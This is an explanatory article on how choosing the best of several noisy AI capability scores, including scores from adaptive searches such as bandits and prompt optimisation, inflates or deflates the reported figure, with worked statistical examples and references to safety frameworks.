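# The winner's curse in AI capability scores found by adaptive search

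## What a capability score from a search is meant to measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. Companies that build AI models run these tests before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The result is usually a single percentage, which depends on both the model and the setup used to test it. Evaluators typically try several setups, varying the prompts, the tools and the software that steers the model from step to step, and report the highest score. Each score is partly luck, and the highest has probably had more good luck than average. The highest of several noisy scores therefore tends to exceed the true value of what it measures, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

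How serious the winner's curse is depends on what the evaluators wanted to measure. People use the same percentage to answer at least five different questions, and it can be far too high for one and far too low for another.

### Why evaluators search at all

A configuration is one complete way of running a model on a task: the prompt, the tools, the agent program (software that carries out the model's requested actions and returns the results to it), the settings and the computation budget. A casual user's default configuration seldom brings out the most a model can do. Elicitation is deliberate work to close that gap. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from AISI, lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model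 criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

The case for searching for a model's best performance is strongest where the worry is misuse, because someone who wants a working cyberattack will not give up after one plain request. After safety training, a model may also refuse a dangerous request that it is still able to fulfil. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* therefore describes developers who keep versions of their models with reduced refusals for testing. A low score from a default configuration could reflect a clumsy prompt, a broken tool, a refusal or a real lack of ability, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

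The distinction matters in practice because developers attach obligations to capability. A capability threshold describes in advance something a model might become able to do and the precautions the developer will take if it does. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI applied the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards.

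Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs thresholds with precautions in a similar way. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail ahead of time which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Scores therefore inform a judgement and do not trigger anything by themselves, but a score that is wrong by ten points makes that judgement less reliable.

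Elicitation in practice is mostly adaptive search. Evaluators try configurations one after another, using earlier scores to decide what to try next or how often to try it. For example, they refine prompts that score well and drop those that score badly. Software can automate this process. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe programs that generate candidate instructions, score them on example tasks, and then revise or select among them until a fixed budget runs out. They point out that the example tasks then both measure configurations and help choose the one whose score will be reported.

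### How noisy one score is

A run is one attempt by a configuration at one task, and here it counts simply as a success or a failure. Two things make its outcome uncertain. The task itself is a draw from a larger pool of tasks that the evaluators might have used, and the model's output usually contains some randomness, so the same configuration can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. The true success rate is the share of runs that a configuration would pass over endless fresh runs on tasks of the same kind. Nobody ever observes it. Evaluators observe the share passed in a limited number of runs, and the standard error tells them how far that share typically strays from the truth. For a true rate p and n independent runs it is

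√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a configuration with a true success rate of 30% gets 50 runs, the standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would score within two standard errors of the true rate, between 17% and 43%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With 200 runs, it is still about 3.2 points.

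*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025), a paper on how well models handle long texts in several languages, applies this formula to test sets of 10 to 500 questions. Accuracy began to stabilize only between 250 and 500 questions. Many agent evaluations, where a single run may take hours, use far fewer.

The formula can also understate the standard error because it assumes independent runs. Ten questions about the same passage, or five attempts at the same task, are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounted for such clusters of related questions on two popular benchmarks and found standard errors up to three times larger than the naive ones. The formula also applies only to pass-or-fail scores, so it gives wrong answers for tasks with partial credit.

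### Five things the number could stand for

An invented example shows how much the candidate meanings can differ. An evaluator wants to know how often a model can break into small practice networks. She builds three configurations, A, B and C, and gives each one 50 runs. (A real adaptive search would shift runs towards the promising configurations, but equal shares keep the arithmetic simple.) Their true success rates, which she doesn't know, are 30%, 30% and 40%, and each configuration has the same chance of success on every task. A passes 21 runs, B passes 14 and C passes 19. She picks A and reports its search score of 42%, which is the share of runs it passed in the data she used to choose it. A was lucky, since a configuration with a true rate of 30% passes 21 or more runs out of 50 only about one time in twenty.

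There is also a configuration D that she never built, with a better debugging tool and ten times as much computation allowed per run. Its true success rate is 55%, which we assume is the highest anyone with the same resources could achieve.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of the chosen configuration | How often will A succeed if people go on using exactly A? | 30% |
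| Highest true success rate among those tried | How good was the best configuration she had built, whether or not she picked it? | 40% |
| Average fresh-data performance of the whole procedure | If someone repeated the search with the same budget and used whatever came out, how well would that work on average? | about 38% |
| Highest success rate reachable with a given budget | What could the most capable user with these resources get from the model? | 55% |
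| Chance of at least one success in k attempts | How likely is someone who tries A five times to succeed at least once? | 83% |

The reported 42% matches none of them.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies and policymakers who test several options and adopt the one that scores best. It measures the winner's score against two standards. In the invented case, the score of 42 is 12 points above the winner's own true mean of 30, and 2 points above 40, the true mean of the best option in the test. The 10-point gap between the top two rows is called the regret, which is what the evaluator loses by choosing A when C was better. The two overstatements always differ by exactly the regret, so an estimate can be close to the best option's true mean while badly misdescribing the option that people will actually use. In the paper's simulations, correction methods that did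 well against one standard could do poorly against the other, so an evaluator has to choose the target before choosing the correction.

The third row takes a step back from A altogether. A might have won this time, but on another day C would have. With these true rates and 50 runs each, C comes out on top in roughly 77 searches out of 100, and A or B in the other 23. The average true rate of whatever the search returns is therefore about 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 30%, or close to 38%. Zhang and colleagues write this quantity as

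θ(B) = E[μ(W_new, â(B; D))].

Here D is the set of tasks used during the search (not configuration D), â(B; D) is the configuration that a search with budget B returns from those tasks, W_new is a fresh task, and μ is the expected score of that configuration on that task. The average is over every search that might have happened. It depends on the budget, so a full answer is a curve showing the average at each budget. If the evaluator had used 200 runs on each configuration, the search would have picked C about 97 times in 100, and the average would have risen to 39.7%.

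This is the figure to ask for when an organisation intends to search again, for example each time a supplier updates its model, or when it is comparing two models that will each get the same amount of tuning. It is the wrong figure for someone who already has A installed. Where nobody searches, the distinction between the configuration and the procedure disappears. (The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, SIREN, estimates a narrower relative of θ(B), with the search already finished and its shortlist fixed.)

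If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. Using the inflated search score instead gives 93%. The chance of at least one success matters when one success is enough and failures have little consequence, as in much hacking, but it hardly matters for a product that has to work the first time.

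The chance of at least one success in five attempts also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose A had passed 30% of runs because it always solved three tasks in ten and never solved the other seven. Five attempts would then be no better than one, and the score would still be 30%. This is why evaluators should compute the chance for each task and then average, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). For a task with n recorded runs of which c succeeded, the estimate there is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that include at least one success. Three successes in ten runs give 1 − 21/252, or 92%, for five attempts. The estimate for a single task varies a lot, but it is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

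Safety policies mostly concern the highest reachable rate, which is the hardest of the five to determine because it depends on configurations that nobody has tested. Its value also depends on whose budget is at issue. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically invest. A novice with a few known tricks could invest much less than a well-funded team able to remove a model's safety training.

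Computation alone can raise this ceiling a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested recent models with very different allowances of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cybersecurity suite were solved only with an allowance of 10 million tokens or more. At the frontier, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured in skilled human working time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. More computation does not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But AISI is right that, generally, a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ended this way, with performance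 on simulated networks still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

Published scores often omit the budget. The public rankings for TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, set time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task but no token limit, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) had to estimate the equivalent in tokens from its own runs. A reader of such a ranking cannot tell which user's ceiling, if anyone's, the score approximates.

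OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to treating a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. In the invented case, the 42% score is 13 points below the 55% that D could reach. Correcting for luck would widen that gap. A fresh test of A would give a score somewhere near 30%, which is a much better estimate for A but 25 points below the ceiling.

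A raw search score is not necessarily a lower bound on the ceiling. If D did not exist, C would be the best possible configuration and the ceiling would be 40%. The reported 42% would then be higher than the model's true success rate with any configuration. A's true success rate is a lower bound on the ceiling, but the search score is a biased estimate of that rate.

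## How choosing the best score inflates it

The inflation of a search score is the score minus the winning configuration's true success rate. It is easiest to calculate when all configurations are equally good, because the winner's lead is then entirely due to luck.

### Twenty equally good configurations

Suppose the evaluator who was testing attacks on practice networks now builds 20 configurations instead of three. They differ only in the wording of the prompt, which happens not to affect performance, and each has a true success rate of 30%. She gives each configuration 10 runs and reports the highest score. The winning configuration will still succeed 30% of the time, on average, in later runs.

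A single configuration with a true pass rate of 30% passes 5 or fewer of its 10 runs about 95% of the time, so a score of 60% looks like good evidence that the true rate is above 30%. But she tests 20 configurations and reports the best score. That score is 50% or lower only if all 20 configurations score 50% or lower, which has a probability of 0.9527²⁰, or about 38%. She therefore reports 60% or more in about 62% of searches. The same calculation for other numbers of passes gives the distribution of the best score.

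| Passes out of 10 | Chance that one configuration gets this many or fewer | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.0% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 37.9% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 80.8% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

The best configuration's average number of passes is the sum of the chances that it passes more than 0 runs, more than 1, and so on up to more than 9. This sum is 5.81. On average, she therefore reports a success rate of about 58% for a configuration that succeeds 30% of the time, an inflation of 28 points.

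The exact calculation doesn't show what the inflation depends on, but a normal approximation does. The score of configuration i is roughly p + σZᵢ. Here p is the true rate, σ is the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) from n runs, and Zᵢ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since p and σ are the same for every configuration, the one with the largest Z wins, and the expected best score is

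p + κ_K·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where κ_K is the average of the largest of K such draws. The winner's true rate is still p, so the second term is the expected inflation.

The values of κ come from the step used above, in which the chance that all K draws fall below some value is the chance that one does, raised to the power K. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the derivation and reproduces a table of results in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. κ is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Some writers use the shortcut √(2 ln K) instead, but Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it holds only for large K. For four configurations it gives 1.67, which is more than 60% too high.

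In the example, σ is 14.5 points, so the expected best score is about 30 + 1.87 × 14.5, or 57%. The exact answer is a point higher because, when the true rate is below 50%, scores can fall further above the average than below it. With 100 runs for each configuration, σ falls to 4.6 points and the expected best score to about 39%.

The number of runs per configuration matters much more than the number of configurations. Doubling the pool from 10 configurations to 20 adds only about 5 points of inflation at 10 runs each. But inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs per configuration, so removing most of it takes many runs. With 20 equal configurations, it takes about 290 runs each to bring the expected inflation down to 5 points, and about 1,830 each to bring it down to 2. If the evaluator can do only 200 runs in total, she could test four configurations 50 times each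 and cut the inflation to about 7 points. She would then try fewer ideas, and one of the 16 she dropped might have been the one that worked.

Because the inflation grows with K, two models are hard to compare if one evaluator searched more than the other. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one on a public ranking because the weaker family's developer privately tested many variants and submitted the best.

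Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive the same square-root rule for leaderboards, where the candidates are rival models. The bias is largest among models of nearly equal ability. They also point out that scores at the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low. In the example, the lowest-scoring of the 20 configurations scores about 6% on average, although it is as good as the winner. An evaluator who drops low scorers after 10 runs will therefore sometimes drop a configuration that deserved more testing.

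### The general result and its history

The winner's curse got its name from auctions for offshore oil leases. Three petroleum engineers argued in 1971 that the company that bids most in these auctions has probably overestimated the oil. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, studied the gap between what decision makers expect from a choice and what they get. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, gave the effect a second name and showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. People keep arriving at the idea independently. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes its author's overlapping paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

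Ben-Haim gives a short proof that does not require the configurations to be equally good or the noise to be bell-shaped. The winner has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the truly best configuration. The truly best configuration's score is right on average, because nobody picked it for its score. The winning score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best true rate in the pool, which the winner's own true rate cannot exceed. The proof assumes that each configuration's score would be right on average without selection, and adaptive search can break that assumption.

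The proof compares the winning score with two true rates. Berman and colleagues call its excess over the winner's own true rate the selective winner's curse, and its excess over the best true rate in the pool the global winner's curse. Inflation is the selective curse. With 20 equally good configurations, the regret is zero, so both curses average 28 points. The two averages differ when some configurations are better than others. In the earlier search among A, B and C, the winning score averages about 41.2% and the winner's own true rate 37.7%, so the selective curse is 3.5 points. The global curse is 1.2 points, and the 2.3-point difference is the average regret.

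The search in that example inflated the score by 12 points, much more than the average. The average describes many searches, and any one of them can be far from it in either direction.

### When some configurations really are better

Equal quality is the worst case. Real configurations differ, and some of the winner's lead is then deserved. Hu and Tang model this by treating the true effects of the candidates as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, to which testing adds noise with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²), which is wider than either. Define

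h² = s²/(s² + e²),

the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. (The notation comes from animal breeding, where h² is heritability. If a breeder selects parents that exceed the herd's average by some amount, the offspring exceed it by h² times that amount.)

The winner's score exceeds the pool's average by about σκ_K. On average, a fraction h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so the expected inflation is

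(1 − h²)·σ·κ_K.

If h² is one third, a winner that scored 30 points above the average is probably about 10 points better than average. A correction called shrinkage uses the same fraction to pull the winning score back towards the average.

A more varied pool produces less inflation. Although σ grows as the true rates spread out, 1 − h² falls faster. Substituting the definitions gives e²κ_K/√(s² + e²), where s appears only in the denominator. If all the configurations are about equally good, the winner is almost by definition the luckiest, but a configuration that is far better than the others wins whether or not it is lucky, so its win is only weak evidence of luck.

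The table applies the formula to 20 configurations with an average true rate of 30%, treating the noise as equal for all of them.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Runs each | h² | Expected winning score | Winner's true rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 57% | 30% | 27 points |
| 5 points | 10 | 0.11 | 59% | 33% | 26 points |
| 10 points | 10 | 0.32 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
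| 0 points | 100 | 0 | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| 5 points | 100 | 0.54 | 43% | 37% | 6 points |
| 10 points | 100 | 0.83 | 51% | 47% | 4 points |

With 10 runs each, even a fairly varied pool leaves most of the inflation in place, because the noise of 14.5 points is much larger than the real differences. More runs also lead to a better choice of configuration. In the most varied pool, the winner's true rate is 41% after 10 runs per configuration and 47% after 100, so the search with fewer runs reports a higher score for a worse configuration.

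Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated a simpler case, with three options whose true values are equally spaced. A fault in the simulation made some of the published figures wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the three true values are equal, the expected inflation is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the noise. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart (the 2006 paper gave 0.22), to 0.21 at two and to 0.07 at three. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures, which make the inflation seem to shrink much faster with spacing than it does. For configurations with 10 runs each, neighbouring true values would have to differ by about 29 points before the inflation fell to 3 points.

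Hu and Tang tested the formula on real searches, in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages by topic. They picked the best rewrite on one set of questions, scored it again on another, and compared the share of its lead that survived with the share that h² predicted. Across nine settings, the prediction was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tended to be too high where a few rewrites failed badly. A few broken prompts widen the spread of true quality and so raise h², but they don't help separate the good candidates, from which the winner comes. Evaluators should therefore be suspicious of a large h² that comes mainly from failures at the bottom of the pool. These were also short text tasks, and the formula may not be as accurate for agents that work for hours.

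### Errors that all candidates share

The discussion so far assumes that each configuration's error is independent. In practice, evaluators usually give every configuration the same tasks, and if those tasks are easy, all the scores rise. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 10 points. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times out of four, and the winner's score is 5 points too high on average. If the errors are identical, the two scores always tie, and both are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average inflation is zero.

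Most evaluations fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of the noise variance in the 20-configuration example is common to all the scores. The noise specific to each configuration then has a standard deviation of about 10 points instead of 14.5, and the expected inflation falls from 27 points to 19. The calculation is the same as before, but with σ and h² computed from only the configuration-specific noise. Half is realistic for at least one kind of search. In Hu and Tang's runs, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite.

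The shared error cancels when the evaluator compares one configuration with another, but it remains in the reported score, which is what people compare with a capability threshold. On freshly drawn tasks the shared error is zero on average, so it adds no bias. In any single evaluation, though, it shifts every configuration's score by the same amount, and here the standard deviation of that shift is 10 points. Testing more configurations on the same tasks does not reduce it.

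An error in the baseline also affects every gain measured against it. Evaluators often report gains over a starting configuration, and if that configuration scored 10 points too low by chance, all 20 gains are 10 points too high. The ranking stays the same, so the error can't be detected from it. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025), a paper on designing experiments with several treatments, separates the error of a reported effect into a part from the treatments and a part from the control group. Only the treatment part involves selection, so correcting for the choice of a winner doesn't remove the control part.

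It is tempting to judge how much error configurations share from how often they give the same answers. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show how this can mislead. They examined five variants of one model on two benchmarks, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions and a set of 1,319 mathematics problems. Over all the questions together, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests near-copies with little room for a lucky winner. But the ranking used the plain average of the two benchmark scores, and the small mathematics set supplied about 91% of the sampling noise in that average. The variants agreed much less on mathematics, so the correlation between their ranked scores was only 0.46. (When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the knowledge test instead of single questions, it rose to 0.92, so the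 answer also depends on what one takes the random draw to be.)

In another of their calculations, 27 related variants call for the same statistical caution as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. Twenty rewordings of a prompt might likewise behave like far fewer than 20 independent tries. Randomness in the model's output weakens the correlation between variants, because it adds luck to each run that other configurations don't share. Agent evaluations, which have many random steps in each run, may therefore have less shared error than tests in which the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

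### Keeping only what beats the incumbent

Many searches keep a current best configuration, the incumbent, and accept a proposed change to it if the change scores higher, rather than comparing a whole pool at once. This rule creates bias even when only one candidate is compared with the incumbent.

If a change makes the configuration worse by e, and the noise in the measured difference also has standard deviation e, the measured gain is −e + eZ, where Z is again a standard normal draw. The evaluator's errors would average zero if she recorded every result, but she accepts the change only if the measured gain is positive, which requires Z to be greater than 1. That happens about 16% of the time, and the average of Z in those cases is φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)), or about 1.53, where φ(1) is the height of the bell curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the area under it to the left of 1. So when she accepts the change,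 she overestimates its effect by about 1.53e on average. If e is 5 points, she records an average gain of about 2.6 points for a change that lowers the true score by 5.

The bias is smaller for better proposals. A change with no effect is accepted half the time, and when accepted, its gain is overestimated by 0.80e on average. A change that truly helps by e is accepted 84% of the time, with an average overestimate of only 0.29e. Acceptance bias is therefore most serious when most proposals are harmful, as is common once the easy improvements are gone. In Hu and Tang's searches, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent.

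Repeating the step makes the loss larger. If the evaluator runs 20 rounds, each with fresh tasks and one proposal that is 5 points worse than the incumbent, she accepts about three of the proposals. The gains she records add up to about 8 points, while the true success rate falls by about 16. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result, in which performance drifts steadily downwards while every accepted change scores as an improvement. Proposing several candidates per round makes the problem worse, because the best-scoring one is more likely to be accepted by luck. Testing each candidate on more tasks reduces it.

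The proof assumes new tasks in every round, but most searches reuse the same ones, so the best configuration so far keeps any luck in its score when it is compared with the next challenger. If that score is 10 points too high, a challenger that doesn't share the luck has to beat the inflated score, and the search may reject real improvements.

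## How the search method changes the bias

In most of the examples so far, the evaluator fixed the number of runs for each configuration before she started. In an adaptive search, earlier scores also influence which configuration gets the next run, when testing ends, and which new configurations she builds. Some of these influences raise scores and one lowers them.

Two families of methods automate such searches. One is bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of runs among options with unknown success rates and give more runs to options that have scored well so far. The simplest version, the greedy rule, always gives the next run to the option with the highest score so far. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each option's score, larger for options with fewer runs, and tests the option with the highest total.

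Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every configuration, tested or not, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial uses a configuration where the prediction, the uncertainty or both are high. The method suits numerical settings such as the token allowance, where neighbouring values tend to give similar results.

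### Unlucky starts

The smallest case has two configurations, A and B, each with a true success rate of 50%. Each gets one run. A third run then goes to whichever is ahead, or to one picked by coin toss if they are tied.

| First runs | Who gets the third run | A's average score | Average of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | Coin toss | 87.5% | 100% |
| A passes, B fails | A | 75% | 75% |
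| A fails, B passes | B | 0% | 75% |
| Both fail | Coin toss | 12.5% | 25% |
| All four cases | | 43.75% | 68.75% |

A's score averages 43.75%, although each of its runs has a 50% chance of passing, because A is more likely to get another run after a pass than after a failure. If A starts with a pass and B with a failure, A gets the third run and fails it half the time, so its score drops from 100% to 75% on average. If A starts with a failure and B with a pass, A gets no more runs and its score stays at zero.

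The higher of the two scores averages 68.75%. In the same data, the score of a configuration named in advance is 6.25 points too low on average, while the winning score is 18.75 points too high. Both biases can occur because either configuration can win. The adaptive rule reduces the inflation, since the higher score would average 75% if a coin toss always decided which configuration got the third run. Giving each configuration two runs would also average 68.75%, but it takes four runs instead of three.

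Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the downward error occurs under any search rule that meets two conditions. A better average must never make an option less likely to get the next run, and when an option is passed over, its results must not affect which of the others is chosen. Greedy and upper-confidence-bound rules meet both conditions.

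Another simulation used three options whose results followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and true means of 2, 1.5 and 1. An upper-confidence-bound rule called lil'UCB distributed 500 draws among them, and the experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The measured averages for all three options were too low. The error for the best option soon vanished because the rule kept returning to it. Under the greedy rule, the error levelled off instead, because a few low early draws can make that rule abandon the best option for good.

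The error can be large in short experiments. With two options whose true means were 1 and 0.75, the averages after eight total draws were too low by 0.26 under lil'UCB and 0.29 under greedy, about the difference between the two true means. The errors also tend to occur together. In 10,000 simulations with five options, at least three of the five averages were too low 74% of the time under lil'UCB. Without bias, that would happen half the time.

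In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) analyzed the bias in long experiments that use UCB1, a standard rule that adds √(2 ln t/n) to the score of an option that has had n of the t runs so far. Relative to the standard error, the bias is largest when several options tie for best and much smaller when one option is clearly best. For two configurations at 50% that share 200 runs, their formula gives a shortfall of less than one percentage point.

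Relative to the standard error, however, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln t), so a hundred times as many runs would cut it by only about a quarter. Rules that explore more have less bias but use more runs on poor options. An evaluator who uses such data to show that a configuration is below a danger threshold will wrongly conclude that it is more often than her stated error rate, because the scores are too low.

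### Stopping when the score looks good

Deciding when to stop based on the results usually raises scores. Suppose an evaluator tests one configuration with a true success rate p, stops at its first success, and reports the fraction of runs that succeeded. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that her score averages p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For p = 30%, that is about 52%. If the first run succeeds, she reports 100%, and no later failures can bring the score down.

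A more realistic evaluator might do 10 runs, stop and report the score if it is at least 50%, and otherwise do 10 more and report the pass rate over all 20. If the true rate is 30%, she stops early about 15% of the time, with an average score of 54%. The other 85% of the time, the score averages 27.9%. The overall average is 31.8%, only 1.8 points too high, but the scores from early stops, which are the most likely to alarm someone, are 24 points too high on average.

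Adaptive search can also make low scores too low. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests prototypes of an online service and stops testing each one if its average revenue crosses a threshold. The measured averages are too high over all prototypes, but too low on average for the rejected ones. Similarly, a configuration that an evaluator sets aside because it never reached her target is probably slightly better than its score. This matters if she later cites that score as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

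A valid statistical test limits how often an option is wrongly declared better, but the size of its lead can still be exaggerated. Shin and colleagues (2019) simulated a test that keeps false alarms to 10% even when the experimenter checks the results after every pair of draws (an "anytime-valid" test). The experimenter drew alternately from two options and stopped when the first was significantly ahead, or after 200 draws. The first option's average was too high and the second's too low, whether or not there was a real difference. The errors were larger when the difference was real, because the test then stopped sooner.

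An evaluator can also stop searching as soon as a configuration reaches a target score. Suppose she tests configurations one at a time, with 10 runs each, and stops at the first that passes at least 6. If every configuration has a true rate of 30%, she needs about 21 of them on average, and the winning score averages 63%. If the true rates were lower, the search would take longer on average, but the winning score would still be at least 60%. The reported score mostly reflects her target, and the length of the search is better evidence of how capable the model is.

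### The combined effect

Most searches combine adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing. Shin and colleagues call each of these rules optimistic if a better result for an option makes the search more likely to run that option again, stop sooner, or report that option. On its own, optimistic sampling makes the option's average too low, while optimistic stopping or choosing makes it too high.

When a search combines all three, the sign of the bias can be found from a quantity that equals 1/N for the reported option, where N is its number of runs, and zero for every other option. If improving one of an option's results, with everything else unchanged, can only raise that option's quantity, the reported score is too high on average. If it can only lower the quantity, the score is too low on average. A better result lowers the quantity when it brings the option more runs and raises it when it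 gets the option reported. If both can happen, the theorem doesn't determine the sign.

When lil'UCB is used to find the best option, it stops once one option has received a set multiple of the runs given to all the others, and reports that option. The reported average is provably biased upward. In simulations of three options with true means of g, 0 and −g, for g equal to 1, 3 and 5, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the rule found the winner sooner and so had less data on it. When every configuration gets the same number of runs, larger differences instead mean less inflation. A configuration that wins an adaptive search quickly may therefore be the best and still have a badly exaggerated score.

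### New candidates written after seeing the scores

The formula for the expected best score in a pool depends on K, the number of configurations. When an evaluator repeatedly rewrites the leading prompt and tests the new version, K isn't fixed in advance. If an early score had come out differently, she would have written different prompts and might have stopped earlier or later.

Much of the earlier result still holds if K is limited. Suppose she will test at most 20 configurations, with 10 runs each on newly drawn tasks. No matter how she uses earlier scores to write a new configuration, the luck in its 10 runs is independent of those scores. The winner's luck can't exceed the most luck any of the 20 configurations had, so the expected inflation is at most roughly what it would be for 20 equally good configurations, or 28 points for true rates near 30%. The argument fails if she reuses tasks,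 because she can then fit new configurations to their peculiarities.

Writing prompts adaptively can bring the inflation closer to that limit. Variations on one leading prompt are probably more alike than 20 unrelated prompts, and more of the winner's lead is luck when the real differences between prompts are smaller.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared an adaptive search with a random search for a reward function that would help a program learn small grid-based games by trial and error. The random search drew 120 candidates in advance. The adaptive search, CMA-ES, produced 12 generations of 10 candidates and drew each new generation from around the best of the earlier ones. A candidate's score was the average success rate during training, from 0 to 1, over three training runs on each of two games.

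The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each search with 10 new random seeds per game. The CMA-ES finalists' scores fell by 0.120, 0.096 and 0.179, while the random-search finalists' scores rose by 0.022, 0.042 and 0.108. After retraining, every random-search finalist scored higher than every CMA-ES finalist.

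A winner's curse would explain why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell, but not why the random-search finalists' scores rose. Metoyer calls the winner's-curse explanation post hoc and says the different sets of seeds could also account for the changes. Two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from the same generation and shared seeds, so their falls are not independent evidence. In a final test with 20 new seeds per game, the reward chosen by CMA-ES showed no statistically significant advantage over the one chosen by random search on the two original games, but it did better on a third game that neither search had used.

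Zhang and colleagues report results that seem to show the opposite. They tuned prompts for 11 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured how far the best score on each shortlist exceeded a reference value. On mathematics questions, the average excess was 3.06 points after random search and 1.43 after DSPy, a program that optimises prompts. On law questions, the averages were 1.90 and 1.01.

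These figures don't show that DSPy causes less inflation, because the reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist, not the winner's true rate. The weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Much of the excess could therefore be the winner's real lead over weaker prompts, and a shortlist whose prompts differ widely in true rate would have a larger excess even if luck played no part.

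### How many runs the winner has

For a given search, the inflation depends heavily on how many runs the winner received. The table compares four ways to divide 200 runs among 20 configurations, each with a true success rate of 30%. The figure for uniform testing is exact, and the others are approximate.

| Method | Runs behind the winner | Inflation of its score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 10 | 28 points |
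| Upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB1) | about 15 | about 20 points |
| Successive elimination | 47 | at most about 13 points |
| Bayesian optimization, 10 runs per configuration | 10 | 28 points, if she reports the best observed score |

Uniform testing gives every configuration the same number of runs, and the losers' scores are slightly too low. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint*, a paper on clinical trials, shows that an option's average error when it loses is its average error when it wins multiplied by −P/(1 − P), where P is its probability of winning. Here P is 1 in 20, so a losing configuration's score is about 1.5 points too low on average.

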